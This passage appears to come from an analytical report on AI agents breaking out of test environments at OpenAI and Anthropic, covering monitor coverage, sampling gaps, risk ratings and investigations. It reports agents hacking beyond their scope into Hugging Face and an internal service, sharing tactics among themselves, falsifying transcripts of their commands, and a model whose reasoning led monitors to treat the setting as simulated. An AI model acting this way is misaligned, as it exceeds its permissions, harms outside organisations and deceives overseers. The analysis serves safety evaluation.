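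Monitors that stop an agent as it acts would have limited the agents without relying on isolation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running on these tests. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. But some of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Both companies checked their monitors against incidents they already understood, which is easier than detecting a new one.

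#### A larger and less average sample

The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these runs at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

The average also understates the danger under conditions like those of the incidents. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, and a large number of ordinary tests could not have made up for that.

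The OpenAI record also shows adaptive bias. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on May 8. Agents succeeded on May 26, gained administrator access to an internal service a month later, and were inside Hugging Face by July 11. They used the message board to share what they had learned, so an estimate based on the May 8 failure would have been far too low by July.

### Revised estimates

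Anthropic has published risk ratings that cover the period of the incidents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report gave nearly the same rating for sabotage, and the April update said "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

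The ratings are words, so readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by half or by a factor of ten. The incidents may not account for the whole change. The April update had already said that a much more capable model with similar behavior would probably get a higher rating, and the August report covered more capable models.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and changed its assumptions about attackers without giving a probability. In its technical report, OpenAI advises organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

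### What hindsight cannot settle

The steps of a break-in are easy to find in an old report once the break-in has happened. The April update also discusses many steps that have not led to any known incident, and a method that flagged every combination of them would have produced many false alarms. To judge a method fairly, an analyst would need to know what else it would have flagged.

The incidents also don't show how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such cases to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced only preliminary answers. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

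The agents had also tried to alter the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications of the commands an agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. An analyst who uses transcripts to estimate risk needs to know which records an agent can change.

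The timing of the reports is a poor guide to how often break-ins happen. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found one from six months earlier. It later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Developers that have not searched as widely may have undiscovered incidents, and their victims may not know either. When Anthropic tried to contact the organizations affected by its first three incidents, neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.
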